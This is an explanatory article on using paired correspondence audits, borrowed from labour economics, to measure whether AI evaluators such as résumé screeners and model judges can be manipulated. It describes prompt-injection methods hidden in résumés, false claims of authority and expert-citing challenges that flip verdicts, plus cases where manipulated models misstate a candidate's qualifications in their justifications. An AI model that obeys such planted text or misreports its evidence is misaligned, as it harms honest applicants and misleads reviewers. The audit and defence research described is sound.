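# Using correspondence audits to test whether AI evaluators can be manipulated

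## Correspondence audits and AI evaluators

In a correspondence audit, researchers send decision-makers matched written applications that differ in one randomised detail, such as the applicant's name, and compare the responses. Social scientists have used the method since 1969, mainly to detect discrimination in hiring and housing. In *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?*, Neumark and Rich (2016) counted more than 80 field experiments on such discrimination in 23 countries since 2000, some with live testers and some with written applications.

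Lately the decision-maker has often been an AI evaluator, an AI system, usually a large language model, that scores, grades, ranks or screens submitted material. Some submitters have begun to add text meant to sway the result. An experiment that can show whether a name changes a decision could also show whether an attempt at manipulation does, and economists have spent thirty years learning how such experiments go wrong.

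### From testers to written applications

Discrimination is hard to observe from outside. *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* (Neumark, 2012) describes an older statistical approach, in which researchers measure how earnings or employment differ by race, control for as many proxies for productivity as the data offer, and attribute the remaining gap to discrimination. But that gap may reflect differences in productivity that the proxies missed. Asking employers directly does little better, because few will admit to breaking the law and some may not know they are doing it.

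Audits avoid both problems by inventing the applicants. Gaddis (2018), in *Audit Studies*, traces the practice to activists and private organisations of the 1940s and 1950s. In the first sizeable published study, W. W. Daniel's team in England doubted that surveys and interviews alone would give an accurate picture, so it also sent out trios of testers, usually a white English, a white immigrant and a Black applicant, to seek housing, jobs and services. The results helped to bring about the Race Relations Act of 1968. In 1969 Roger Jowell and Patricia Prescott-Clarke replaced the testers with written applications. They posted 256 applications for 128 white-collar jobs, matching white British-born candidates with candidates from four immigrant groups, and took care even over the handwriting.

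Written applications did not replace in-person testers for another three decades. In 1977 the US housing department commissioned 3,264 in-person audits across 40 metropolitan areas, and in 1989 and 1990 the Urban Institute, a research organisation in Washington, sent matched pairs of testers to apply for several hundred vacancies. The Urban Institute studies drew sharp criticism, especially from the economist James Heckman and the legal scholar Peter Siegelman. Testers were told in training about "the pervasive problem of discrimination in the United States", and a tester who expects a cold reception may help to cause one. Matching was also imperfect, because testers paired by height, age, dialect, dress and even hairstyle still differed in ways that an employer could see in an interview. Neumark adds that close matching can make the remaining differences matter more, because a trivial difference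 can decide the outcome when everything else is equal.

### The 2004 résumé experiment

In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered these criticisms by using only paper applications. They took real résumés from two job-search websites, removed the names and contact details, and swapped schools and employers between cities, so that a Boston job-seeker's history became the template for a Chicago applicant. From Massachusetts birth certificates for 1974 to 1979, they picked first names far more common in one racial group than in the other. Then they asked people in public places in Chicago what race each name suggested. They dropped Maurice and Jerome because many people did not see them as African-American names, even though they were distinctively so in the birth records.

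Between July 2001 and May 2002, the researchers answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements for sales, clerical, administrative and customer-service jobs in the two cities. They sent most employers four résumés, two stronger and two weaker, and randomly assigned an African-American-sounding name to one résumé in each pair. They then counted the messages employers left on a set of voicemail numbers.

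They sent 4,870 résumés, half with white-sounding names and half with African-American-sounding names. Résumés with white-sounding names got callbacks 9.65% of the time and the others 6.45%, a ratio of 1.5. A white-sounding name raised the callback rate by as much as eight extra years of experience would have. Stronger résumés did not close the gap. They raised the callback rate from 8.50% to 10.79% for white-sounding names, but only from 6.19% to 6.70% for African-American-sounding names, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

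Most of the advertisements provided no evidence about the effect of race, because 83% of them produced no callbacks. The finding comes from the difference between the 8.4% of advertisements where employers favoured applicants with white-sounding names and the 3.5% where they favoured applicants with African-American-sounding names.

Much of the study's force comes from randomisation. The same résumé went out sometimes under one kind of name and sometimes under the other, so no hidden difference in schooling or skill could line up with race except by accident. The decisions were also real ones, in that employers with vacancies to fill chose whom to telephone. And the researchers did not have to know what any employer was thinking. Neumark's algebra makes this last point exact. In simplified form, and for an outcome that rises smoothly with perceived productivity, such as a wage offer, one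 test yields

$$\Delta = \gamma + (\bar{x}_B - \bar{x}_W)$$

where $\Delta$ is the Black applicant's outcome minus the white applicant's, $\gamma$ is the penalty that the employer attaches to race itself, and $\bar{x}_B$ and $\bar{x}_W$ are the employer's average guesses about whatever the résumés leave out. An audit measures the sum. It cannot separate dislike from a stereotype about productivity, but American law forbids employers to act on either, and US courts let organisations that run audits bring discrimination claims on the evidence. Declared intentions would have been a poor substitute. Employers who described themselves in their advertisements as equal-opportunity employers showed no smaller a gap than the rest.

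Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledged three limitations of their study. It measured callbacks, a crude outcome that doesn't show who would be hired or at what wage. The names only suggested race, and some employers may not have noticed. The study also covered only jobs advertised in newspapers, so it missed people who find work through friends.

### Systems that judge

AI evaluators are probably easiest to find in hiring. SHRM, the American professional association for human resources, reported in 2026 that 27% of organisations use AI in recruiting, more than in any other personnel function, and that résumé screening and matching are among the most common uses. In essay grading, the model receives a student's text and a marking scheme and returns a grade. In peer review, the model reads a manuscript and produces comments and a score. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) compared several such systems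 with human reviewers' scores.

AI developers also use models to mark the answers of other models, which they call "LLM-as-a-judge". *SciIntBench* (2026), a test of whether models respect the norms of research integrity, used two models to judge 21,600 answers, and three people checked a sample of 1,000. The two models agreed 96.3% of the time when both returned a usable judgment. This is good evidence that their judgments are consistent, but weaker evidence that they are accurate. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) warns that a model judge may consistently prefer a style of answer that does not reflect quality, and two judges could share that preference.

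The number of new vacancies each week limited how many résumés Bertrand and Mullainathan could send to employers, but audits of AI evaluators have no such limit. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) applied the method to AI evaluators in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, looking for race and gender bias. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), which follows the design of a large audit of US employers by Kline, Rose and Walters, tested language models on 24,024 Black–white pairs of invented candidates. These audits are less persuasive than the originals in some ways, because the researchers often write the evaluator's instructions themselves and no one's job depends on the result. Such an audit shows how a model behaves under one set of instructions, which may or may not resemble the system an employer uses.

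### Bias and susceptibility

An evaluator is biased when its verdict depends on who submits the work, and susceptible to manipulation when its verdict depends on an attempt to influence it. The degree of susceptibility is how far and how often verdicts move in the manipulator's favour. An auditor tests for bias by varying a sign of identity, such as a name, and for susceptibility to manipulation by varying a manipulation cue, which is content added to a submission to get a better verdict without improving the work itself.

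An evaluator can show little bias and still be easy to manipulate. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested a résumé-screening system for both problems, using 210 résumés, 14 job descriptions and four language models. Changing the names on the résumés, including Indian surnames associated with caste, revealed little or no bias in any of the models. But requests hidden in the body of a résumé succeeded about 96% of the time, a weakness that testing only the names would have done almost nothing to reveal. When the researchers marked off the résumé text from the organisation's own rules and permissions, the rate fell below 6%. The models' stated reasons also often diverged from their decisions, which is another argument for observing what an evaluator does, as the labour economists did.

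Verdicts can also change for reasons unrelated to identity or manipulation. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, varied the wording, structure and polish of invented candidates' résumés while holding the evidence of competence fixed. The most accurate of the small open models they tested reversed 29.6% of its matched decisions, and another reversed 41.4%. If an auditor adds a manipulation cue to a résumé and the verdict changes, the auditor can't yet attribute the change to manipulation, because any edit might have caused it. To control for this, the auditor can also test a placebo cue, which is neutral content of the same length, place and style, and subtract its effect.

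Bias and manipulation also differ in who can benefit. An applicant cannot easily take on another person's identity, but anyone can add a sentence to a résumé, and the advantage may shrink as others do the same. *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (Baxi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled experiment in which a model ranked ten résumés of equal quality, one of which contained an inserted passage of praise. (In computer security, "prompt injection" means planting text in the material a model reads in order to steer its output.) With DeepSeek-V3.2, the short passage raised the résumé by about four places on average. With the older GPT-4o-mini, it raised the résumé by less than one place, though a passage that directed the model's decision raised it by more than two. With DeepSeek, the benefit fell towards zero once about 80% of the candidates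 had inserted text.

Some real applicants do try to manipulate AI evaluators. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, searched 196,682 résumés from hireEZ, a recruiting-software company, for text that a machine would extract but a human reader would not see. About 1% of the résumés contained such text, and more than 90% of those had no instructions to the model, only hidden professional content such as lists of skills or invented experience. An audit that tested only explicit instructions would therefore miss most of what applicants do.

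### Carrying the method over

Fully adapting the correspondence audit from testing for bias to testing whether AI evaluators can be manipulated is still a proposal, though several studies from 2026 carry out parts of it. The proposal combines economists' work on audits, security researchers' work on prompt injection, and newer studies of how models behave as judges.

The experiment by Baxi and colleagues comes closest to a correspondence audit. It varies a manipulation cue while holding the candidate's qualifications fixed, and it shuffles the order of the résumés in every round. But it uses a résumé with nothing added as the comparison, so the measured gain includes any benefit from adding an ordinary sentence. Roy and colleagues test names and manipulation in one system. *Beyond Imitation* extends the idea to peer review, using inserted text that human reviewers never saw. The size of the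 effect depended partly on how the experimenters obtained the score. It was only mild for one reviewing system, AI Reviewer, when a separate model judge assigned the score, and for another, AgentReview, when the system assigned the score itself.

The objections to correspondence audits also apply when the method is used on AI evaluators, and they concern matching, power and realism. Matching concerns whether the two versions differ only in the detail under test. Heckman and Siegelman showed that even when the averages match perfectly, a pass-or-fail outcome can mislead if one group varies more than the other. Power concerns whether an audit includes enough pairs to detect an effect when most pairs produce the same answer for both versions, as most of the 2004 job advertisements did. Realism concerns whether the decision-maker treats the material as it would treat a genuine submission, and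 AI evaluators may be harder to fool than employers were. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) gave five current models sets of applications that were identical except for the name. When asked afterwards what the request had been for, the models nearly always identified a fairness test.

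## How a paired audit of an AI evaluator runs

*Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), a hiring audit by Gaebler and colleagues, covers the whole procedure, from collecting applications to analysing ratings. This journal version tested eleven language models, and a first version, released in 2024, tested eight. The researchers obtained 1,373 applications for teaching jobs at a large Texas school district through a public records request. They kept the 801 that included both a résumé and a recorded video interview, and converted everything to text. As far as they knew, the district did not use AI to assess applicants, so they built a simple evaluator. They gave a model the job description, résumé and interview transcript, and told it to summarise the candidate and then rate them from 1 to 5 on experience, professionalism, fit and whether to hire.

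The researchers started by comparing how the real applicants fared by race and gender, much as New York City requires of employers who use automated hiring tools. The result depended on the cut-off score. GPT-3.5 selected Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones when only a 5 counted as success, but less often when a 4 was enough. The estimates were also imprecise and could not separate bias from real differences in qualifications, so they turned to a correspondence audit.

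### Base items and versions

The researchers used the 801 dossiers as base items and made eight versions of each, one for every combination of four races (Asian, Black, Hispanic and white) and two genders. Details other than the name on the résumé can also suggest a teacher's gender, such as a quote from a pupil who calls the teacher "Ms." or "Mr.", a mention of a husband or wife, or a women's college. The team therefore removed names, titles, pronouns, colleges and remarks about family or ethnic background, then added a name, title and pronouns to match each version. It picked the college at random from three comparable Texas universities, regardless of the version's race or gender.

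For each group, the team chose twenty pairs of first and last names from North Carolina's voter file that a statistical model linked strongly to that group. If they had used only one name per group, an odd association with that name could have looked like an effect of race. In the journal article's *Supplemental Material*, the researchers accounted for the effect of each name and found that their estimates hardly changed.

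Real applications resemble what an evaluator would see in use, but nobody knows for certain which candidates are better. Chen and Xiao instead invented 102 candidates at set levels of competence so they could check whether a model preferred the stronger ones. Either way, the base items should cover a range of quality, because an audit that used only excellent items would leave the scores little room to rise. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, tested a system that scores students' short written answers. They sorted the answers into ten bands by score and took up to two from each band for every question.

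### Checking that the cue registers

If an evaluator shows no preference between two names, it may be fair, or it may not have associated the names with any group. Gaebler and colleagues checked for the second possibility by giving the models the altered applications in a separate task and asking only for the candidate's race and gender. In most cases the answers matched the intended identity more than 90% of the time, about as well as names signal identity to human readers. The exceptions came mainly from weaker models that refused to answer or replied with nonsense.

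Some audits skip this step. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), which varied the names of start-up founders, lists the lack of a check on its 36 names as a limitation. *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026) used a lighter check. A model rewrote 566 real résumés to express different attitudes to AI, and the same model then quoted the phrases that expressed the attitude and confirmed that the rewrite met the request. This catches outright failures, but a second model or a human reader would be a more independent judge.

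When testing a manipulation cue, the auditor first has to check that the cue reaches the model. Software that extracts text from an uploaded file may drop the cue, and the audit would then compare two identical submissions. The auditor can inspect the extracted text where the system allows it. The auditor should use a separate session for any questions to the evaluator about the cue, because asking would draw attention to it.

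### Submitting the versions and recording the verdicts

An employer who received the same résumé under two names would probably notice, so Bertrand and Mullainathan sent each employer different résumés. With a language model, an auditor can submit every version of one dossier, each in a new session with no record of the others. The auditor then compares the model's judgments of the same dossier, so no group can end up with better résumés by chance. This works only if the sessions are separate, which an auditor should confirm for any product that stores earlier submissions.

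Randomisation still matters for the choice of name or wording and for the order of submission. If the auditor submits all the plain versions on Monday and all the versions with the cue on Tuesday, and the provider updates the model overnight, the effect of the update would look like an effect of the cue. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) guarded against this in a study of a model judge by using a fixed model version and completing all 17 main runs on the same day.

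The auditor also needs a rule for missing verdicts. Most of the models in the Texas audit almost always returned a usable rating, but Mixtral 8x7B failed to in 25.7% of cases. It failed 6.3 percentage points more often for Asian candidates than for white ones, so dropping the failures would leave groups that no longer match. This could be a bigger problem in a manipulation audit, because an evaluator that detects the cue may refuse to give a grade. A refusal is a result, and often a bad one for the applicant, so it makes sense to decide in advance how to count refusals and to report how many each version received.

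### What the Texas audit found

The 2024 version tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. They rated women moderately higher than men, and generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates above white ones. The 2025 version found the same pattern across eleven models and described the preference as slight. If the ratings had decided who was hired, hiring rates would have differed between groups by a few percentage points, with the largest gaps at the strictest cut-offs. GPT-3.5 still showed the pattern when the researchers reworded the instructions, left out the interview, or moved the job to a mostly white district in West Virginia. They suspect that the pattern came from post-training, the stage at which developers try to correct a model's biases, but they did not test this.

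The uncertainty estimates cluster errors by dossier. Each model rated eight versions of 801 applications, giving 6,408 ratings, but the eight ratings of a strong application will all tend to be high. Treating the ratings as if they came from 6,408 unrelated candidates would misstate the uncertainty.

All these models are now old, and several newer audits have found little or no effect of names. Even at the time, the direction of the effect was not fixed for a given model. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* also tested a version of GPT-3.5, but with invented profiles and a yes-or-no answer, and found that it favoured white-sounding names by 2.12 percentage points. The different task may explain the conflicting results, which supports Gaebler and colleagues' advice to audit each application of a model separately.

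### From a name to a manipulation cue

To test for manipulation, the auditor leaves the name alone and adds a manipulation cue to one version in each pair. Let $Y_i(1)$ be the verdict on base item $i$ with the cue and $Y_i(0)$ the verdict without it. For $n$ base items, the manipulation effect is

$$\hat{\tau} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)\right]$$

If the audit includes a placebo cue, $Y_i(0)$ is the verdict on the placebo version. When the evaluator gives scores, the effect is measured in points on its scale. When it gives a pass (1) or fail (0), the effect is the difference in pass rates between the two versions.

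Taking the difference within each pair removes whatever the two versions share, such as the evaluator's general harshness or the essay's underlying weakness. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends comparisons within items for this reason. He also warns researchers never to run statistical tests directly on a model judge's scores, because the judge's biases can produce false findings. That warning concerns scores that stand in for human judgment. An audit studies the evaluator's verdicts themselves, so the auditor can analyse them directly. The warning would apply if the auditor used another model to decide whether the cue had improved the work.

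### An example with 800 pairs

Suppose an auditor submits 800 matched pairs to an evaluator that passes or fails each submission, and gets these results:

| | Passes without the cue | Fails without the cue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Passes with the cue** | 216 | 48 | 264 |
| **Fails with the cue** | 24 | 512 | 536 |
| **Total** | 240 | 560 | 800 |

The pass rate is 264/800, or 33%, with the cue and 240/800, or 30%, without it. The manipulation effect is therefore 3 percentage points.

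In 728 of the pairs, both versions received the same verdict. The difference comes entirely from the 72 discordant pairs, of which 48 favoured the cue and 24 went against it. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no data, asks whether a split that uneven could easily be due to chance. If the cue had no effect, each discordant pair would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. Seventy-two tosses should give about 36 heads, with a standard deviation of about 4.2, and 48 is 2.83 standard deviations above that. Squaring this gives McNemar's statistic:

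$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(48-24)^2}{72} = 8.0$$

where $b$ is the number of pairs that pass only with the cue and $c$ the number that pass only without it. Chance alone would produce a value this large about once in 200 audits. A 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from roughly 0.9 to 5.1 percentage points, so the auditor can be fairly confident that the cue helps but not about how much.

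An auditor who ignored the pairing and compared 264 passes out of 800 with 240 out of 800, as if they came from unrelated submissions, would miss the effect, because a gap of that size between two independent groups would arise by chance about one time in five. Most of the variation in the verdicts comes from differences in quality between base items, and the paired analysis removes that variation.

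The choice between versions of McNemar's test can matter in small audits. Some textbooks subtract 1 from the difference before squaring, which would lower the statistic here from 8.0 to 7.3. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared five versions across 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 pairs. They advise against that correction and against the usual "exact" test, because both miss real effects too often. In one medical study they reanalysed, eight of 21 pairs were discordant and split seven to one. The uncorrected test gave a p-value of 0.034 and the exact test 0.070, on opposite sides of the conventional 0.05 threshold. For small samples they recommend an adjusted exact test, the mid-p test, which gave 0.039. The choice hardly matters with large numbers. For GPT-3.5, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* had 953 discordant pairs favouring the white-sounding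 name and 443 favouring the Black-sounding one, a difference that would be decisive under any version of the test.

McNemar's test assumes that the pairs are independent. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* used four pairs for each job posting, and a model that is lenient on a posting may be lenient on all four of its pairs. The study therefore also calculated the uncertainty by resampling whole postings, which changed none of its main conclusions. An auditor who tries five wordings of a cue on the same essay should group the results by essay for the same reason.

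The average also doesn't show how many verdicts changed in each direction, which might matter to a would-be manipulator. In the example, 48 of the 560 submissions that failed without the cue passed with it (8.6%), and 24 of the 240 that passed without it failed with it (10%). On those figures, adding the cue looks like a reasonable gamble for someone who expects to fail and a poor one for someone who expects to pass. But with only one verdict per version, the auditor cannot tell how many of these 72 changes the cue caused.

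### Judging each version many times

An AI evaluator can reach different verdicts when given the same input twice. Yorke had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts, with its temperature, a setting that controls randomness, at zero. Repeating the identical run changed the outcome for 21.2% of the prompts on average, but moved the overall score by only about one point on a 100-point scale. Between the first two runs, 56 changes favoured one model and 49 the other, so they nearly cancelled out. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had three newer models mark the same Thai bar-exam answers three times at temperature zero. Claude 4.6 Opus was almost perfectly consistent, but Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro were not.

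If an evaluator passes a submission with probability $p$ each time, two independent judgments of it will disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$. That is 50% for a submission that passes half the time and 18% for one that passes nine times in ten. Discordant pairs therefore appear even when a cue has no effect, so the share of verdicts that flip is a poor measure of susceptibility by itself. An excess of flips in the manipulator's favour over flips against is better evidence.

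An auditor can have an AI evaluator assess the same application fifty times, which no employer would agree to do. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) did this with two small OpenAI models and found that 44.7% of the variation in their scores came from the models' own inconsistency. By averaging many judgments of each version, an auditor can estimate how likely that version is to pass and see which submissions the cue affects. Each result is then a proportion instead of a pass or fail, so McNemar's test no longer fits, and the auditor analyses the average difference between versions of each base item.

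Repetition cannot fix every kind of error. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, found that models were often consistently too harsh or too lenient, so more readings only made the wrong score more precise. A paired audit avoids part of this problem because constant harshness or leniency cancels out when the two versions are compared. Repetition also cannot make up for a narrow sample. *Auditing a Moving Target* made 5,400 calls in each run, with 25 repeats of every founder profile, but the profiles accompanied a pitch for an AI language-learning tool, so the results are precise for that pitch and much weaker evidence about pitches in general.

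### What a null result leaves open

Gaebler and colleagues warn against reading too much into an audit that finds no effect of names. They imagine an evaluator that deletes names and pronouns before it rates anyone. A name audit would correctly find no effect, yet an applicant's work history or way of speaking could still reveal race or gender and influence the rating. In their own data, after they had removed the obvious signs from the real applications, a simple statistical model could still predict race and gender quite accurately, and the gaps in selection rates barely changed. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a similar finding that identity leaked from de-identified résumés across nine open-weight models.

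An evaluator that resists one manipulative cue may respond to another. Walsh and Ivan added several kinds of text to 545 real student answers and had a system built on GPT-5 models score them again. Restating the scenario made the answers 77% longer but barely changed the average score. Repeating the whole answer lowered the average from 3.11 to 2.82 on a five-point scale, while adding a single stock phrase raised it to 3.28. That rise was small, and the phrase was somewhat relevant to the skill being tested, so adding it was not purely manipulation. Still, an auditor who had tried only the restatement would have concluded that added text doesn't help.

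In *Gaming the Answer Matcher*, Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026) studied evaluators that compare an answer with a correct reference answer. They had models write longer answers, offer several answers when unsure, or include the right answer alongside conflicting ones. None of these tactics raised scores, and they often lowered them. This is good evidence that these three low-effort tactics don't work against evaluators with a reference answer. However, a résumé screener has no such reference, and none of the tactics involved instructions addressed to the evaluator.

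## What an honest evaluator should do with a manipulation attempt

Several of the tactics Khatore and colleagues tried earned submitters lower scores than a plain answer would have. An auditor can't tell from the score alone whether that was resistance, a fair penalty or an overreaction. Bias audits mostly avoid this problem because they have a benchmark. Equally qualified applicants should get equal treatment, so a name should have no effect, and a reliable difference in either direction counts against the employer.

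A manipulation audit has no agreed standard. The two versions of an essay differ in something the submitter did, and people can reasonably disagree about whether that should affect the mark. The auditor has to choose a standard before seeing the data, because the same result can pass under one standard and fail under another.

### Three standards

Under the simplest standard, the evaluator should ignore the attempt and give the verdict it would have given without it. This standard suits tasks where the verdict describes only the work, such as marking an exam. It is also the closest to the benchmark used in a bias audit.

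An organisation might instead want the evaluator to penalise the attempt. An employer filling a position of trust could treat a hidden instruction as evidence about the candidate's honesty. The placebo version is important here because an evaluator that marks down both versions may be penalising any added text. A penalty can also punish an innocent applicant, since a recruitment agency or CV-writing service may have inserted the text without telling them.

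The third option is to flag the attempt and let a person decide. The average verdict is then of little use, because the measured effect could be zero whether the evaluator flags every attempt or none. The auditor also has to record how often the evaluator flags the manipulated version and how often it flags the placebo.

| Effect of the cue on the verdict | If it should ignore the attempt | If it should penalise the attempt | If it should flag the attempt |
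|---|---|---|---|
| **Zero** | Correct | The evaluator missed or tolerated the attempt | Unclear without the flagging rates |
| **Positive** | Susceptible | Susceptible | Susceptible, though a flag may limit the harm |
| **Negative** | Overreaction, or the cue spoiled the work | Correct, if the placebo has no such effect | The evaluator has pre-empted the person's decision |

An average of zero can also hide a mixture of rewards and penalties, which meets none of these standards.

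A positive effect looks like a failure under all three, unless the added content contains real evidence or the person asking for an exception has the right to grant one.

### A rule in place of equality

One large experiment on people used a benchmark other than equal treatment. *Global Shell Games*, by Findley, Nielson and Sharman, tested firms that set up shell companies, which do no business of their own. Criminals can use these companies to hide money if nobody knows who owns them. The Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, therefore expects the firms to identify their customers and to look harder at risky ones. A firm that treats a risky customer like any other is breaking the rule.

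The researchers posed as 21 invented consultants and sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 firms in 182 countries. The placebo email came from a consultant in a rich country with little corruption, such as Norway. Other versions, assigned at random, signalled a risk of corruption or terrorist financing, cited the rules, or offered extra money for confidentiality. Two coders sorted each response into one of five categories: full compliance (a demand for certified identity documents), partial compliance, non-compliance (no documents required), refusal and silence.

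In the international sample, 8.7% of placebo emails and 8.9% of emails that signalled corruption drew an offer of a company with no documents required. That near-zero difference was a failure here, although it would be reassuring in a discrimination audit. Full compliance fell from 18.9% for placebo emails to 15.2% for those that signalled corruption. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports that firms were still largely insensitive to risk when the researchers repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021.

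The offer of extra money, the closest parallel to a manipulation cue, cut full compliance from 18.9% to 14.2%. But it also cut the share of firms that asked for no documents from 8.7% to 6.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. An auditor who recorded only one of these outcomes would have been misled about the money's effect.

A firm's silence was hard to interpret, as an AI evaluator's refusal is, because the firm might have been complying with the rules by ignoring a suspicious customer. The researchers therefore sent a harmless enquiry to firms that had never replied. In the international sample, 91% of these firms ignored that too, so most of the silence had nothing to do with risk. Some of it probably did, because 58.1% of the emails suggesting terrorist financing went unanswered, compared with 44.9% of the placebo emails.

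### The same request with and without authority

An employer can write a rule of this kind for its own AI screener. A request to waive a qualification is an attack if it comes from a candidate, but it may be a legitimate exception if it comes from the manager in charge of hiring policy. Roy and colleagues based the second half of their résumé-screening study on this distinction, after examining how models score and rank candidates in the first half. They used 56 résumés, four for each of 14 jobs. Half met the requirements and half lacked three of them.

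Senders asked the model to waive unmet requirements, shortlist a candidate regardless, or reject a qualified candidate. The surrounding software identified the sender to the model, so the researchers could keep the request the same and change only the sender's authority.

When the model was given only the hiring rule, it complied with 65% of unauthorised requests to shortlist a candidate. That fell to 6%, whether the instructions barred all users from changing the rule or allowed only certain users to change it. Marking the user's text to distinguish it from the organisation's instructions lowered the rate to about 1%.

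An auditor who tested only unauthorised requests would give a perfect score to a system that refuses everyone, including managers entitled to make exceptions. Roy and colleagues therefore sent matched requests from authorised users as well. When permissions and marking were both in place, three of the four models complied with every authorised request. All four complied much less often with ordinary users and with users who falsely claimed to be administrators.

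Text inside a résumé is a simpler case, because no candidate has the authority to change the rules. The researchers inserted passages that demanded a result, claimed a false exemption or argued for a looser standard of evidence. Overall, compliance fell sharply once the researchers marked off the résumé text, but the models differed widely. A plain warning that the résumé was not a source of instructions was enough for GPT-OSS-120B. MiniMax-M3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro improved markedly when the researchers also marked the résumé text throughout, but Nemotron-3-Ultra kept complying even then.

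The researchers also checked whether the models' stated reasons still matched their decisions. A waiver lets a candidate through without a required qualification. If the model records that the candidate has it, a later reviewer cannot tell whether the candidate was qualified, had an authorised exception or manipulated the system.

The check covered 2,191 comparisons in which the model's ordinary decision was the opposite of what the attacker wanted. The attack reversed 93 of these decisions, and all 93 came with a new problem in the justification. In some, the model now recorded a missing qualification as present, and in others it still gave reasons for the old decision. This is to be expected, because the evidence in the résumé had not changed, and a model that had assessed it correctly could hardly reverse its decision without misdescribing the evidence or contradicting itself. Eight of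 the 2,098 decisions that held also developed a new problem in the justification, which an audit that compared only decisions would have missed.

### Challenging a verdict

Counter-arguments are harder to judge than claims of authority because they may point out a real mistake, which a good evaluator should correct. Universities let students appeal their marks for this reason. Dutta and Moharir (*Stability vs. Manipulability*, 2026) asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both now old models, to choose the better of two answers in each of 100 pairs. They then challenged the verdicts by expressing doubt, citing experts who disagreed or offering reasons for one of the answers.

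Without a challenge, repeating the original question changed two of 200 verdicts, and a neutral invitation to reconsider changed none. The invitation serves as a placebo, showing that merely asking again does not cause reversals. When a challenge favoured the answer the judge had rejected, 49% of verdicts changed, and 74% changed when the challenge cited experts.

For 86 of the pairs, the researchers knew which answer people preferred. Of the reversals on these pairs, 64% moved away from the human preference, which sounds as if the challenges mostly misled the judges. But the judges had agreed with people 68% of the time to begin with. They abandoned 45% of those correct verdicts and corrected 54% of the wrong ones:

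$$\frac{0.68 \times 0.45}{0.68 \times 0.45 + 0.32 \times 0.54} \approx 0.64$$

A judge that changed its verdicts at random would have done slightly worse, with 68% of its reversals harmful, because it started with more correct verdicts than incorrect ones. The gap between 54% and 45% is a better measure of discernment, and it is small. The same caution applies to *Jagged Judges* (2026), a persuasion study covering 14 judging tasks, which also sorts reversals into corrective and corrupting ones.

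Every challenge in this test opposed the verdict, so the researchers could not tell whether a judge was adopting the answer the challenge favoured or just becoming more likely to change its verdict. In a second test, they chose which answer to favour without regard to the verdict. The judges changed 19.4% of their verdicts and chose the favoured answer 1.8 percentage points less often than after the neutral invitation. About 9% of verdicts must have moved towards the favoured answer and about 11% away from it.

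Dutta and Moharir conclude that challenges make these judges reverse themselves without steering them in a chosen direction. That is hard to reconcile with the first test, because if judges gave way to half of the challenges that opposed them, the second test should have shown a large net movement towards the favoured answer. The 49% figure comes from only two related models and 100 pairs, so it is weak evidence about how often a manipulator would get a particular result.

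### Cues that point both ways

In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, Ravikiran and Vohra (2026) presented the outside opinion before the model answered. They gave four models 5,000 multiple-choice questions in English and four Indian languages, each in 11 versions, for a total of 220,000 answers. For each question they picked one wrong option and attributed it in turn to an expert, a majority of people, a student and another AI system. In other versions the expert or the majority chose the right option, and a control version added a neutral sentence of similar length. The models were answering questions rather than marking work, but an auditor could use the same design to test an evaluator.

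When a model had answered a question correctly without any cue, it switched to the wrong option 41.1% of the time if the expert endorsed that option and 12.5% of the time if the majority did. Across all questions, accuracy was 49.9% with the neutral sentence, 30.0% when the expert was wrong and 84.9% when the expert was right.

Whether the models were gullible to follow the expert depends on how often experts are right. If an expert is right with probability $q$, whatever the question, a model that hears the expert's opinion will have an expected accuracy of

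$$84.9q + 30.0(1-q)$$

per cent. This exceeds 49.9% whenever $q$ is above about 0.36, so the models would do better with the opinion of any reasonably competent expert than without it. An audit that used only wrong cues would have found nothing but harm. A manipulator, however, isn't an expert who sometimes errs, and will name whichever answer serves his purpose. A habit of deference that improves accuracy with honest sources can therefore be easy for a dishonest one to exploit.

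Probability theory gives a rough idea of how far an opinion should move an evaluator. Suppose a source is right with probability $r$ and its errors fall evenly across the wrong options. On a question with $k$ options, its endorsement of option X should multiply the odds of X against any other option by

$$\frac{r(k-1)}{1-r}$$

With ten options, and a source whose errors are spread evenly among the wrong ones, an endorsement of X multiplies the odds of X against the model's own answer by 2.25 if the source is right 20% of the time, by 9 if it is right half the time, and by 81 if it is right 90% of the time. Suppose a model gives its own answer a probability of 90% and X 2%, so the odds are 45 to 1 against X. It should keep its answer if the 50% source endorses X, but switch if the 90% source does. The switch will sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one, but it will still have been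 reasonable. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, likewise argue that whether a change of answer is warranted depends on the support available at the time, not on the outcome.

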